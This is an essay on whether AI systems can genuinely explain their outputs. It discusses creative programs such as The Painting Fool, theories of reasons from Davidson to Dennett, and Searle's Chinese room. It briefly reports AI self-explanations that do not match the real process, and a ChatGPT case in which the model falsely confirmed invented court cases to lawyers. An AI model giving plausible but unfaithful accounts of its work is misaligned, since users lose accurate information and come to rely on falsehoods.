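# Can AI systems explain their outputs without understanding them?

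## What is being asked when a machine is asked why

To explain an output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to say why the system produced it, such as why it chose a word in a poem, a colour in a portrait or a verdict on a loan. An explanation can describe the computation, naming the rules, scores and data that led to the output, or it can describe what the system liked, believed or meant, as a person might when explaining a choice. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the second kind can be genuine when it comes from a machine, and about whether the first kind leaves anything out. People who build creative software have debated this most directly, because audiences ask artists for their reasons and tend to want the same from a program that writes or paints. Their debate rests on an older one in the philosophy of mind about whether a computer can mean anything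 by its words.

A computer-generated poem and its commentary show the difference. *Full-FACE Poetry Generation* (Colton, Goodwin and Veale, 2012) describes a program that writes a poem from the day's news. One of its poems, "Relentless attack", draws on a Guardian report of a violent assault in Rochdale and contains the line "the wild relentless attack of a snake". The program also printed a commentary that describes a bad news day and includes the statements "I decided to focus on mood and lyricism" and "I like how words like attack and snake sound together".

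The designers' description of the program gives a different answer. Each of 12,820 stored articles has a sentiment score between −5 and 5, the average of the scores that a dictionary assigns to its words. If the articles of the past 24 hours score below average, the program sets its "mood" to bad and picks one of the five gloomiest articles. It extracts key phrases, joins them to similes from the web and fills templates with the results. It generates 1,000 candidate poems and prints the one that ranks highest. The ranking uses one or two of four measures: how well the poem's sentiment fits the mood, how rare its words are, how many constraints on rhyme and line length it meets, and how relevant it is to the article.

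The commentary looks odd beside these rules. The program bases its choice of measures on the article only when the article is extremely emotional or yields few key phrases, and neither rule can produce the pair "mood and lyricism", so "I decided" refers to a random draw. "I like" probably refers to a rhyme constraint, which two lines meet if they end in the same unit of sound, as "attack" and "snake" do. The designers wrote the templates for this wording by hand. Each phrase is based on a record of real events in the program, but none of those events looks much like deciding or liking.

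### The terms

An output is anything a system produces, such as a poem, a chord or a refusal. A step explanation, or syntactic explanation, cites only the operations, rules, scores and data that produced the output. The account of the 1,000 ranked candidates is a step explanation. So is the statement that debt and income level weighed most in the denial of a loan, an example from *What is an intelligent system?* (2020). A reason explanation cites what the producer wanted, believed, meant or valued, as "I like how these words sound" does. The term comes from the philosophy of human action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a reason explanation cites the considerations that the agent saw as favouring the action.

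A self-explanation is an explanation of an output by the system that produced it, and it can give either steps or reasons. The Painting Fool, a program that the computer scientist Simon Colton has developed since 2001, painted visitors' portraits at a Paris gallery in 2013 and printed a commentary on the back of each. *You Can't Know my Mind*, by Colton and Ventura, reports that the program averaged the sentiment of ten recent newspaper articles and, when the figure was very low, sent the sitter away with a printed text about why it could not paint. A note giving the average would have explained the refusal in steps, while a note about a black mood would explain it in reasons. Colton and Ventura said they spoke of the software "being in a mood" to help audiences follow what it was doing.

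Syntax is the form of symbols, together with the rules for handling them by form alone. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. The constraint that pairs "attack" with "snake" is syntactic, and it would work as well on nonsense words with the same endings. The fact that a snake is an animal with a dangerous bite is semantic. The Rochdale poem shows that text can follow syntactic rules and still miss the meaning. Its source article described an assault that fractured a seventeen-year-old's eye sockets. The program took "eye sockets" from the article as a key phrase and produced "the high-level function of eye sockets", which fits the template, but nothing in the published procedure connects the phrase to an injury.

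### How the question arose

Research on computational creativity, the field that builds such programs, long concentrated on the poems and pictures and left programmers to explain them. In 2012 Charnley, Pease and Colton, in *On the Notion of Framing in Computational Creativity*, proposed that the software should do some of the explaining. Their starting point was Michael Craig-Martin's *An Oak Tree* (1973), a glass of water on a shelf beside a text in which the artist insists that the glass is now an oak. Without the text, they argued, the glass has no creative value. They then studied thirteen interviews with artists by the broadcaster John Tusa and settled on three questions that a program might face: "Why did you do X?", "What did you mean when you did X?" and "How did you do X?"

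Answering "how" means listing steps, and software has an advantage here because people forget what they did. An evolutionary art program, which breeds images over many generations, can record every ancestor of the finished picture. The other two questions require reasons, and the proposals for answering them are less developed. Charnley and colleagues granted that it makes limited sense to speak of a program's life or attitudes. They suggested that a program could draw on its "career", meaning its past output and how people received it, and simulate whatever else was missing. They also held that any computer-generated output displays intent, because the process that made it has an aim. This is a very weak standard, since a thermostat has an aim in the same sense and few people would ask about its intentions.

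Five years later, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, imagined that The Painting Fool could converse without limits, had to answer truthfully, and was asked why it had painted someone's portrait in a particular way. It would answer that a newspaper article had set a simulated mood, which drove its artistic choices. Asked why it used the newspaper, it would say that its programmer had told it to. Asked why the programmer wanted that, it would say that the newspaper supplies an interesting backstory, which makes the program appear more creative. They doubted that any existing creative system could explain its intentions without ending up at its designer's goals. Colton and Pérez Ferrer (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years of The Painting Fool Project*, still found it reasonable to place the origin of creativity more with the programmer than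 with the system.

*Explainable Computational Creativity* (Llano, d'Inverno and colleagues, 2020) called for programs that explain themselves while they work. Its title refers to the study of creative systems that can explain their processes, decisions and ideas to a human partner throughout a collaboration, and can learn from the partner's replies. The paper's motivating case was SpeakeSystem, a program that improvised with the saxophonist Martin Speake for BBC Radio 3 in 2015. Afterwards Speake, the program's designer and an audience member annotated a recording. The audience member wondered what the two players had been thinking during one passage. The designer could say that a reset function occasionally made the program drop Speake's patterns, but not what had happened at that moment.

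Llano and colleagues then wrote the reply they would have liked the program to give: "I was enjoying what my partner was playing here". If a system had produced that sentence, the listener would have had a very different kind of answer from a log of the reset function, and some reason to wonder whether to believe it.

### Truth, meaning and grasp

A genuine explanation might have to meet three demands. It should fit what happened (truth), its words should have content (meaning), and the explainer should understand it (grasp). Understanding here means seeing why something is so, and people show it by drawing consequences, handling new cases and correcting errors.

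Everyday examples show that an explanation's truth, its meaning to the listener and the understanding behind it can occur separately. A museum's audio guide may play a painter's account of a picture that is accurate and meaningful to the visitor, though the device understands none of it and cannot answer a follow-up question. An engineer who knows exactly why a bridge cracked can lie to an inquiry and blame faulty steel. A printer that flashes "E7" whenever paper jams signals the fault accurately, but the code means nothing to an owner who has lost the manual. A pupil may know what all the words mean in "the sky is blue because air scatters short wavelengths more" and still have no idea why sunsets are red.

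The audio guide's words mean something to the painter and the visitor but nothing to the machine, so the example also raises the question of whose meaning counts. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, raises the same question. In it, someone who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in the language by following a rulebook.

Engineers have mostly measured something other than the system's understanding. *What is an intelligent system?* lists two tests for a system's explanations: how easily users understand them, and their fidelity, meaning how precisely they describe the internal mechanisms that produced the result. Fidelity is the truth demand applied to steps. An explanation that meets it is faithful, and one that merely convinces people is plausible. Plausibility without fidelity can do harm, as in a case that Sarkar (2024) retold in *Large Language Models Cannot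 Explain Themselves*. Lawyers in New York filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had checked the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and named legal databases that supposedly held them.

### The argument against machine reasons

The case for doubting a machine's reasons comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reason explanation describes states of its producer: what the producer wanted, believed, meant or valued.
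2. It is genuine only if those states exist and helped to produce the output.
3. A system that only manipulates symbols has no such states.
4. So the reason explanations of such a system are not genuine.

Premise 1 follows ordinary usage. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief is false, but the explanation is still correct because it describes his reason for killing her.

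Premise 2 requires that the cited state exist and that it influence the output, and a state can exist without influencing the output. If a poet loves the sound of hard consonants but chose a word only to fill out the line, she gives a false account when she cites that love as her reason. The news poet has a similar problem. Colton and colleagues reported that the scores of a day's 1,000 candidates differed little, so the chosen measures influenced the poems less than they would have liked. Even if such a measure counts as a "liking", it had little effect on the poems.

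Several arguments support premise 3. Guckelsberger and colleagues applied Searle's conclusion to creative software, arguing that a program that reduces creation to handling symbols cannot give those symbols meaning, and so cannot have goals that matter from its own perspective. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) raises a similar doubt about generative AI, which appears unable to represent or desire its target output beforehand. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, started from theories of what reasons are. If reasons are causes or dispositions, it is unclear how anything inside an opaque model could count as treating a fact as favouring a decision. If a reason explanation must show that a decision looked good from the decision-maker's perspective, it requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and Graff finds none in such models.

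The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in premise 3. The news poet's designers published its procedure, and no step requires it to like anything. A large language model is a network whose billions of numerical settings come from training on text. It has no such published procedure, and part of the dispute is whether it only manipulates symbols. The argument may therefore be sound for the news poet but unsettled for the language model.

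One response to this conclusion is to drop a machine's talk of reasons and explain its outputs only by the steps that produced them. Graff favours such causal explanations, arguing that talk of reasons creates false expectations and perhaps over-reliance. Sarkar would have a language model warn users that it cannot explain its own behaviour, because its "explanation" is just another run of the same text predictor, without access to the weights and activations behind the original answer. This reasoning holds only if the model really lacks that access, a condition Sarkar states. Explaining only the steps can also leave out what users need. Sarkar points out that people seldom explain themselves by their neurology, and that someone whose software has written a spreadsheet formula needs to know how the formula works far more than how the model works.

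The other option is to keep the reasons a system gives but treat them as fiction. In *Experiments in Text-2-Tool-Use for Relatable Computational Creativity*, Colton (2026) conceded that language models "are not reliable witnesses to their own creative processes" and left users free to pretend that they are talking to a person.

Those who reject the conclusion can deny premise 2. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because that is the most effective way to predict and explain what it does. On a relaxed reading, a reason explanation that helps people in this way needs no further inner state to back it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) takes a similar, practical position that giving people a coherent picture of a system's behaviour is a goal in its own right, whether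 or not the picture is philosophically correct. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more guarded and treats whether an "as-if" description warrants any stronger claim as a separate question. The news poet does badly even by the relaxed standard. It picks its measures afresh for each poem, so a reader who used "I like how these words sound" to predict tomorrow's poem would often be wrong.

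Or they can deny premise 3. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that training a system only to minimise a measure of error may still produce, as a by-product, internal states that play the role of beliefs. Whether a given system has them is then largely an empirical question. This argument uses Dennett's idea differently, taking the usefulness of treating a system as an agent as evidence that it is one. Guckelsberger and colleagues instead accepted the premise for symbolic software and proposed building another kind of agent, whose goals would arise from the need to keep itself in existence.

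Refuting premise 3 would not show that any particular answer is correct, though. A language model could have beliefs and preferences and still, when asked why it wrote a line of verse, name one that had nothing to do with the line.

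## What makes something a reason and not only a cause

Something can help cause a line of verse without being the poet's reason for it. Tiredness may have led her to write a short line, even if she never treated it as a point in favour of one. An answer to "why?" can therefore correctly name a cause without giving a reason.

### Kinds of reason

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If she acts on that fact, it is also her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in child obesity would still be a normative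 reason for the tax, but it would not be her motivating reason.

Some facts explain an act without counting in favour of it or motivating the agent. For instance, the fact that Othello believes Desdemona is unfaithful explains the murder, but her supposed infidelity is what motivates him. Other causes never enter the agent's thinking. If a driver brakes late because a pill has made her drowsy, the pill explains the delay, but it is not her reason for doing anything.

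A cause can be mental and still not be a reason. In an example adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn, someone turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, and sees nothing in favour of having it on. His disposition causes the action, but he does not seem to be acting for a reason. Many philosophers conclude that people who act for a reason must see something in favour of what they do. Others object that angry people smash appliances without thinking that it does any good.

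Most philosophers also now reject the view that a motivating reason is a mental state. Othello, for example, deliberates about what Desdemona has done and hardly at all about what he believes. He must still believe or know the consideration he acts on, so acting for a reason still requires mental states. To give a reason for its output, a program would therefore have to cite something it took to favour that output, and reading out an internal variable labelled "mood" would not be enough.

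### Davidson's argument

In the early 1960s many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". These philosophers held that this explanation does not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" overturned that consensus.

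Davidson held that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind, such as wanting them or thinking them a duty, and believes that this act is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will provide it, and she unknowingly alerts a prowler. Her reason explains why she flipped the switch but not why she alerted the prowler, even though she did only one thing, because she had no wish or belief about prowlers.

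Davidson's main argument is about the word "because". Suppose a woman cycles to work. She wants to get fit and believes that cycling will help, and she also wants to avoid the parking fee. If she cycles only to avoid the fee, fitness is a reason she had but not the reason why she cycled. Both wishes make cycling look equally sensible, so something else must distinguish them. Davidson's answer was that only the wish to save money caused her to cycle.

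This argument rests on the lack of a better account, so opponents can respond by offering one. Carl Ginet proposed that an intention accompanying the act picks out the reason, whether or not that intention causes the act. But the causal view has remained dominant, and it provides much of the support for the second premise of the argument against machine reasons. A consideration that makes an output look sensible may have had nothing to do with producing it.

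Davidson also saw that a reason must do more than cause an act. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. The climber knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. A reason has to cause an act in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

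### Rules that serve a reason

A program can do what a good reason favours without acting on that reason. Many websites reject passwords with fewer than twelve characters. Attackers can guess short passwords quickly, which is a normative reason for the rule and was the site owner's motivating reason when she asked for it. The program only counts characters, and it would still reject short passwords if there were no attackers. "It rejected my password because short ones are easy to guess" is true as shorthand for what the owner thought.

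The test of what would happen if the attackers retired is close to a standard philosophers use for human action. *Against Coercion* (2026), an article about aligning AI systems, adopts a weak version of this standard from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if it has a mechanism that, in at least some alternative situations, would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. The agent need not be clever or consistent. The password rule fails even this weak standard because no fact about attackers could change what it does.

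*Against Coercion* holds that language models arguably already show some responsiveness to reasons, because no exact algorithm could handle demanding exchanges with people without keeping track of what they want. If a user asks for a birthday poem and adds that the recipient has just lost her job, a model may well drop the joke about promotion. The job loss is a reason against the joke, and the output changes accordingly.

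### Why The Painting Fool painted as it did

When The Painting Fool painted portraits in Paris, more steps separated its designers' reasons from its output than in the password rule. The average sentiment of the day's news could make the program refuse a sitter. It also set a simulated mood, which influenced the artistic choices in the portraits the program did paint. Two sitters with very similar faces could therefore get quite different portraits if one of them came on a day of bad news.

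The news made a difference to the picture, so it meets Davidson's demand for a cause. It is less clearly a reason, and the same doubt can arise with a human painter. If a painter reads about a flood, feels low and reaches for grey without thinking, the flood explains the grey as the pill explains the late braking. But if she thinks grey suits a day on which people drowned, she has a reason for using it. A mood set by averaging resembles the unthinking case, because the average contains nothing about the sitter or about why bad news should affect her portrait.

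Guckelsberger and colleagues imagined interrogating a program. Its first answer, about the article and the mood, at least concerns its own workings. Its second answer is that its programmer told it to read the newspaper, and at that point the reasons become the designer's.

Another person's request can be one's own reason for acting. A portraitist may paint in blue because her client asked for it. She wants the fee, or wants to please the client, and believes that using blue will achieve this, so she has both the attitude and the belief that Davidson requires. By contrast, The Painting Fool had no desire that following the instruction would satisfy. The instruction was part of its code, and the program had no way to weigh it. "My programmer told me to" therefore gives a cause of what the program did, and anyone looking for a reason has to ask about the programmer.

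The programmer wanted a backstory that would make the program appear more creative. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this circular, because the sitter asked about a creative act and learned that its purpose was to look creative. In their view, the exhibition software could appear intentional only at the first level of questioning. Software that invents its own consistent colour preferences can answer one more question, but the sitter can then ask where those preferences came from.

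Chains of why-questions run out for people too. A man who says he pulls weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn may have no answer when asked why he wants one. Davidson allowed for this, noting that when people say they did something "for no reason", they usually mean they had no reason beyond wanting to do it. The gardener's chain ends in something he wants himself, while The Painting Fool's ends in something its designer wants, and that difference matters much more than the length of the chain.

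### Goals of the system's own

Guckelsberger and colleagues wrote that the goals of symbolic creative software come only from people and do not reside in the system itself. The simulated mood was stored in the system, so they must mean "reside" in a stronger sense. On their account, a goal belongs to a system when it arises from the system's own concern, and they looked to living things for an example of such a concern.

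Their remedy comes from enactive artificial intelligence, a framework that Froese and Ziemke published in 2009. Unlike a stone, a cell has to keep taking in energy and rebuilding itself to continue existing, so things around it are good or bad for it whatever an observer thinks. The framework sets two conditions for an artificial agent to have goals of its own. Constitutive autonomy requires the agent to generate its own identity, as a cell does when it produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Adaptivity requires the agent to regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to how close it is to breaking down.

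Having a body is not enough to meet these conditions. The designers of Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba with a human pianist, hard-coded its goals, and it fails to operate when the pianist departs from the expected protocol. Built-in curiosity is not enough either. In a project called Curious Whispers, simple robots play tunes to one another, seek out tunes that are neither too familiar nor too strange, and make their own when they hear nothing interesting enough. Guckelsberger and colleagues doubted that this curiosity could give the robots intentions of their own, because they could not see how choosing such tunes affects a robot's survival.

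They pointed to empowerment as a quantity that engineers could compute. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses, and is usually defined as the most information those actions could carry about its later sensor readings. If an agent's actions can reliably produce eight different readings, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A robot stuck in a hole, where every action leads to the same reading, has an empowerment of 0 bits. An agent that keeps its empowerment high will tend to avoid situations in which it can no longer act. In simulations by Guckelsberger and Salge, an agent that maximised empowerment behaved adaptively.

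The origin of people's values poses a problem for the proposal. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that human creative values arise from a network of influences. A painter may have learned to love ochre from her teacher, and nobody concludes that the love is really the teacher's. They could reply that the painter, unlike any program, also has a stake in her own survival. But a self-maintaining robot would get its concern for survival from the engineer who built it, much as people get theirs from evolution. If an outside origin does not disqualify that concern, it is hard to see why it should disqualify a preference about colours.

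Whether the love of ochre is hers seems to depend more on what she does with it. She applies it to pictures her teacher never saw, defends it against critics and might give it up if it stopped working. The Painting Fool could not question the rule that linked the news to its mood, or revise it when a portrait turned out badly. A program that could do these things with a goal its designer supplied would have a better claim to own that goal, whether or not it had to keep itself in existence.

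Self-maintenance also seems to have little to do with choosing a colour. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has a goal of its own, but that goal has no bearing on whether a portrait should be grey or blue. A robot that had to earn its electricity by selling portraits might choose blue because blue sells, which would be a reason, but probably not the artistic kind the sitter wanted. People's artistic reasons often have no connection with staying alive, and some painters have gone hungry to buy paint.

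Guckelsberger and colleagues concede much of this. They call the gap between their minimal agents and human creativity one of the biggest challenges ahead, and they accept that the two conditions may be necessary but not sufficient. They hypothesise that agents that keep improving their chances of survival will develop more complex forms of creativity. They add that people might not recognise this creativity, because what such an agent values would depend on a body very unlike a human one.

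### Reasons as patterns in behaviour

Under Dennett's intentional stance, it doesn't matter where a goal came from. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* compares this stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance would predict a chess computer's next move by calculating the flow of electrons through it, and someone taking the design stance would work through its code. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. They then rank the twenty or thirty available moves from wisest to most foolish and expect the computer to play one of the top four. This method takes far less work and is usually good enough. Dennett holds that beliefs and desires are the patterns in behaviour that make the method work, and that the machine needs nothing more inside it to have them.

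Zerilli applied the idea to networks that make decisions about people, arguing that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified. The explanation must be short enough to understand and must match what the system does. People already accept such explanations from one another. When a council bans tall buildings, residents ask which considerations influenced the majority, without needing scans of the members' brains.

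One of Zerilli's examples is a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Suppose it has learned to give a high-risk rating to anyone over 21 whose offence scores above 8 on a ten-point scale. An observer who treats this rule as one of the tool's beliefs can predict that a well-behaved eighteen-year-old whose first offence scores 7 will get a low rating. Real systems can be almost as easy to predict. Researchers found that an offender's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the scores of one American tool that used 137 variables.

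The approach can also expose a bad reason. One network learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Under the intentional stance, it believed that snow indicates a wolf, and anyone who knows about wolves can see that this belief doesn't justify the classification. Sometimes it is harder to tell whether a system's reason is a good one, even when the reason itself is clear. A medical system might treat asthma as a sign that a pneumonia patient will recover, because asthmatics in its records recovered more often. They probably did so because doctors treated them more aggressively, so the pattern is no reason to treat an asthmatic less urgently.

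Baum, Mantel and colleagues reached a similar view in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by asking when a person can be responsible for a decision that software helped to make. They imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, who wants to keep an applicant, April, under consideration, but the hiring software leaves her out of its top three. If Herbert knows only that the software disagrees with him, he has no good way to tell which of them is right. If he learns that it marked her down for having less work experience, he can check whether that is true and ask whether experience should count for so much.

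Baum and colleagues loosen the notion of a motivating reason so that April's work experience can count as the software's reason. On their functional account, a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining the output, and the system need not be aware of it. They keep Davidson's causal condition by requiring the explanation to cite information that actually contributed. But they also suggest that if a system contains no decision process in the relevant sense, people could still produce good enough explanations by interpreting its behaviour from outside. This weakens the causal condition, because such an interpretation can fit the behaviour without identifying what produced it.

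*The Reasons of AI Systems*, a later work by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues from the same group, argues that it can be fitting to explain AI systems' outputs by the systems' own practical reasons. It starts from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. Baum and colleagues had already made the related point that a well-functioning system responds to facts that are normative reasons, across many situations and not by luck. Working well is some evidence that a system responds to reasons, but it isn't enough to establish this, because the password rule also works well within its narrow task without responding to any reason.

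### Whether this makes reasons too cheap

If any information that helps determine an output can count as a reason, then the average score of ten newspaper articles was The Painting Fool's reason for its portraits, and the temperature of a room is a thermostat's reason for switching on the heating. Having reasons would then do little to distinguish a program from other systems. Dennett applied the intentional stance to clams and thermostats, and Guckelsberger and colleagues contrasted their own account with it partly because one could apply the stance to any system.

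The defence is that the stance is justified only when it makes a system easier to predict. Zerilli, following Dennett, says that it is unwarranted for something as simple as an alarm clock and becomes almost unavoidable as a machine grows more complex. The Painting Fool's mood is a simple case. Anyone who knows the averaging rule can predict a refusal from the day's scores, and adding that the program felt gloomy doesn't improve the prediction. There is no comparably short account of the rules for a network with millions of settings, so describing it as having beliefs can save a great deal of work.

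This defence makes a system's reasons depend partly on how hard it is to explain the system in other ways. Someone who could compute the whole network in her head would not need to attribute reasons to it, but it would be odd if her ability meant that the network had no reasons. Dennett answered that the patterns are there for anyone to find, and that a perfect calculator who ignored them would miss something real. This is plausible for chess, where the goal of winning unifies thousands of different moves, but it helps less with a system that has no goal beyond behaving as it does.

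Zerilli admits that the risk tool is nearly in this position. Its goal is to assign risk scores like the ones in its training data, and its "desires" are trivial beside its beliefs. That may not matter for a parole decision, because a prisoner who wants to challenge a score mainly needs to know what the tool took to indicate danger. It matters much more for a portrait, because the sitter already knows that The Painting Fool aimed to produce one and wants to know what appealed to it about painting her that way.

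An explanation can also predict a system's outputs without identifying what the system acted on. Zerilli considers a model that uses criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race, but does not use race itself. Zerilli grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but considers it still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It would indeed alert people to an injustice. By Davidson's standard, though, it would give the wrong reason, just as it would be wrong to say that the cyclist rode to get fit. An engineer who relied on it would look for race among the inputs and find nothing to remove.

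Some accounts of creative software and language models require even less. Colton, Pease and colleagues, in *Stakeholder Groups in Computational Creativity Research and Practice*, suggest a "creativity stance", in which people interpret a program as though it were being creative to understand its behaviour better, rather than to predict it. But prediction was supposed to be the test that separates useful attributions from idle ones, and this stance drops it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) says that what people want from an explanation is "reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense". The cyclist's wish for fitness meets that condition, because she really has the wish and it makes sense of her cycling, but it is not why she cycles.

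The intentional stance is a useful way to describe language models, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends it because it allows precise descriptions without exaggerated philosophical claims. The paper also notes that these models may adapt to seemingly arbitrary things, such as incidental features of a prompt. To check whether a model acted for a given reason, we therefore need to test it on cases where that reason and an incidental feature would lead to different outputs. *Can AI systems have free will?* suggests that such a test should compare alternatives, because intentional explanations are contrastive, meaning they explain why a system did one thing and not another that was open to it.

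A version of Davidson's climber shows why the test has to go beyond a single change. Suppose a user asks a language model to choose colours for a poster, mentions that many readers are colour-blind, and gets black and yellow. The mention may have worked only by accident, by pushing an earlier request for pastels out of the text the model can process, so that the model gave its default colours. In that case, the readers' colour blindness is a good reason to choose black and yellow, and the mention of it caused the choice, but the model did not choose them for that reason.

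Further requests would show whether this was an accident. If the user now says that the readers cannot tell yellow from white, or that none of them is colour-blind after all, a model that was using the information should adjust its colours to match, while one that had merely lost the request for pastels would not tend to do so. Passing many such tests would be good evidence that the model responds to the fact as a reason, without anyone having to show that the model cares about its own survival.

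*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) would still deny that the model chose for a reason. It argues that such systems select among alternatives by likelihood, consistency or an external score. A model may generate several explanations of a problem and return the most frequent one without understanding them as competing reasons or endorsing any. This alone does not settle the matter, because a description of a brain's firing neurons would not mention reasons either. The article's deeper objection is that a model's words have only the meaning that people give them. If that is right, the model cannot treat the readers' colour blindness as a reason, because nothing in it is about colour blindness.

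## Whether symbol manipulation can carry meaning

The best-known argument that a program's words mean only what people take them to mean comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which imagines a man in a locked room. Searle directed the argument at programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Readers will say that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

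### Searle's room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined taking the computer's place. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to which others, and he identifies them all by shape alone. The people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and they call what he passes out "answers", but he knows none of this. In time, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, as any English speaker would. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones. He does everything with the Chinese that the computer does, so Searle concluded that the computer understands nothing either.

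In 1984 he gave a short derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* presents in roughly these steps:

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax alone does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. So a program alone does not amount to a mind and is not enough to produce one.

The room is there to support premise 3, since the man has all the syntax of a Chinese conversation and none of its meaning.

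Searle denied only that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. He thought that machines can obviously think, because brains are machines, and he allowed that Martians might think with a different chemistry. A computer might therefore understand for some further reason, such as what its parts do physically. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The conclusion is false because carrying out a recipe produces a physical thing with properties that the written recipe lacks.

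Searle replied that water pipes or an English speaker could run the same program, and since neither would understand Chinese, the program can't be what produces understanding. His argument works only if it is clear that nothing in those cases understands Chinese, which his critics dispute.

### Asking the room why

Suppose someone outside the room asks, in Chinese, why its answer was that the man in the story didn't eat his hamburger. A rulebook good enough for conversation will cover this question, and the reply will be "Because it was burnt, and he left angry without paying". The questioner then opens the door and asks the man inside, in English, why he gave that answer. If he is truthful, he can say only that he received certain shapes and followed a rule for copying out others. He can't mention the hamburger, because he doesn't know there was one.

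The man has given a true step explanation. He understands every instruction he cites, but he has no idea what he is explaining. One can therefore understand all the steps that led to an output without understanding the output. His explanation is also useless to anyone who wants to know why the answer should be no.

The room's output is a reason explanation, and a good one despite the man's ignorance, since an angry exit is a good reason to think that the hamburger went uneaten. The explanation may also correctly identify what made the difference to the answer. In another of Searle's stories, the customer is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and the answer changes to yes. The output therefore depends on the facts that the reason cites, as Davidson would require. The thought experiment casts doubt on whether anyone in the room took those facts as a reason. The man did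 not. He may have had reasons for following the rulebook, such as hoping that someone would let him out, but they would have been the same whatever the story was about.

Questions about the room itself are different. If someone asks in Chinese whether it likes hamburgers, it might reply "Yes, I love the smell of the onions". This reason is true only if something in the room loves that smell, and the man may hate onions. Facts in a story cannot make it a good reason. The thought experiment is therefore a stronger objection to reasons about the speaker than to reasons about a subject that others can check. It does not settle whether something other than the man could understand the Chinese, and most of the replies start from that question.

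### Three replies and Searle's answers

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, much like a computer's processor, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant hamburger. Searle also objected that the reply would imply his stomach has a mind, because it processes information at some level of description.

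Critics deny that a person must understand whatever goes on inside him. Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. The philosopher David Cole argued that if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the replies will depend on the program and its database, not on Searle's own height or breakfast. Cole inferred that anyone who understood the Chinese would be a different person from Searle, with different beliefs and desires. His argument is a version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply.

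If Cole is right, the two answers to "why?" would come from two speakers, and the man's ignorance would not show that the Chinese speaker lacks understanding. But his argument identifies only who would understand if anyone did, not whether anyone does. Differing from the man is not enough to show understanding, since a character in a novel also has traits that differ from the author's but does not understand anything.

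Proponents of the robot reply concede that a program shut in a room understands nothing, and propose giving it a body with a camera and limbs. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Without his knowing it, some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some that he passes out move the legs, which gives him more work but doesn't help him understand. He also noted that proponents of the reply give up the claim he was attacking, since they accept that understanding takes more than handling symbols. Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that his failure to understand is not evidence about other links.

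In the brain simulator reply, a program reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the program with a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse and the man opens and closes valves according to the rules. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

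In the original room, Searle could report that he understood nothing, but he can't report whether the pipes understand, so he relies on a feeling that plumbing doesn't. Paul and Patricia Churchland distrusted such feelings. They compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. The Churchlands added that no neuron in a brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

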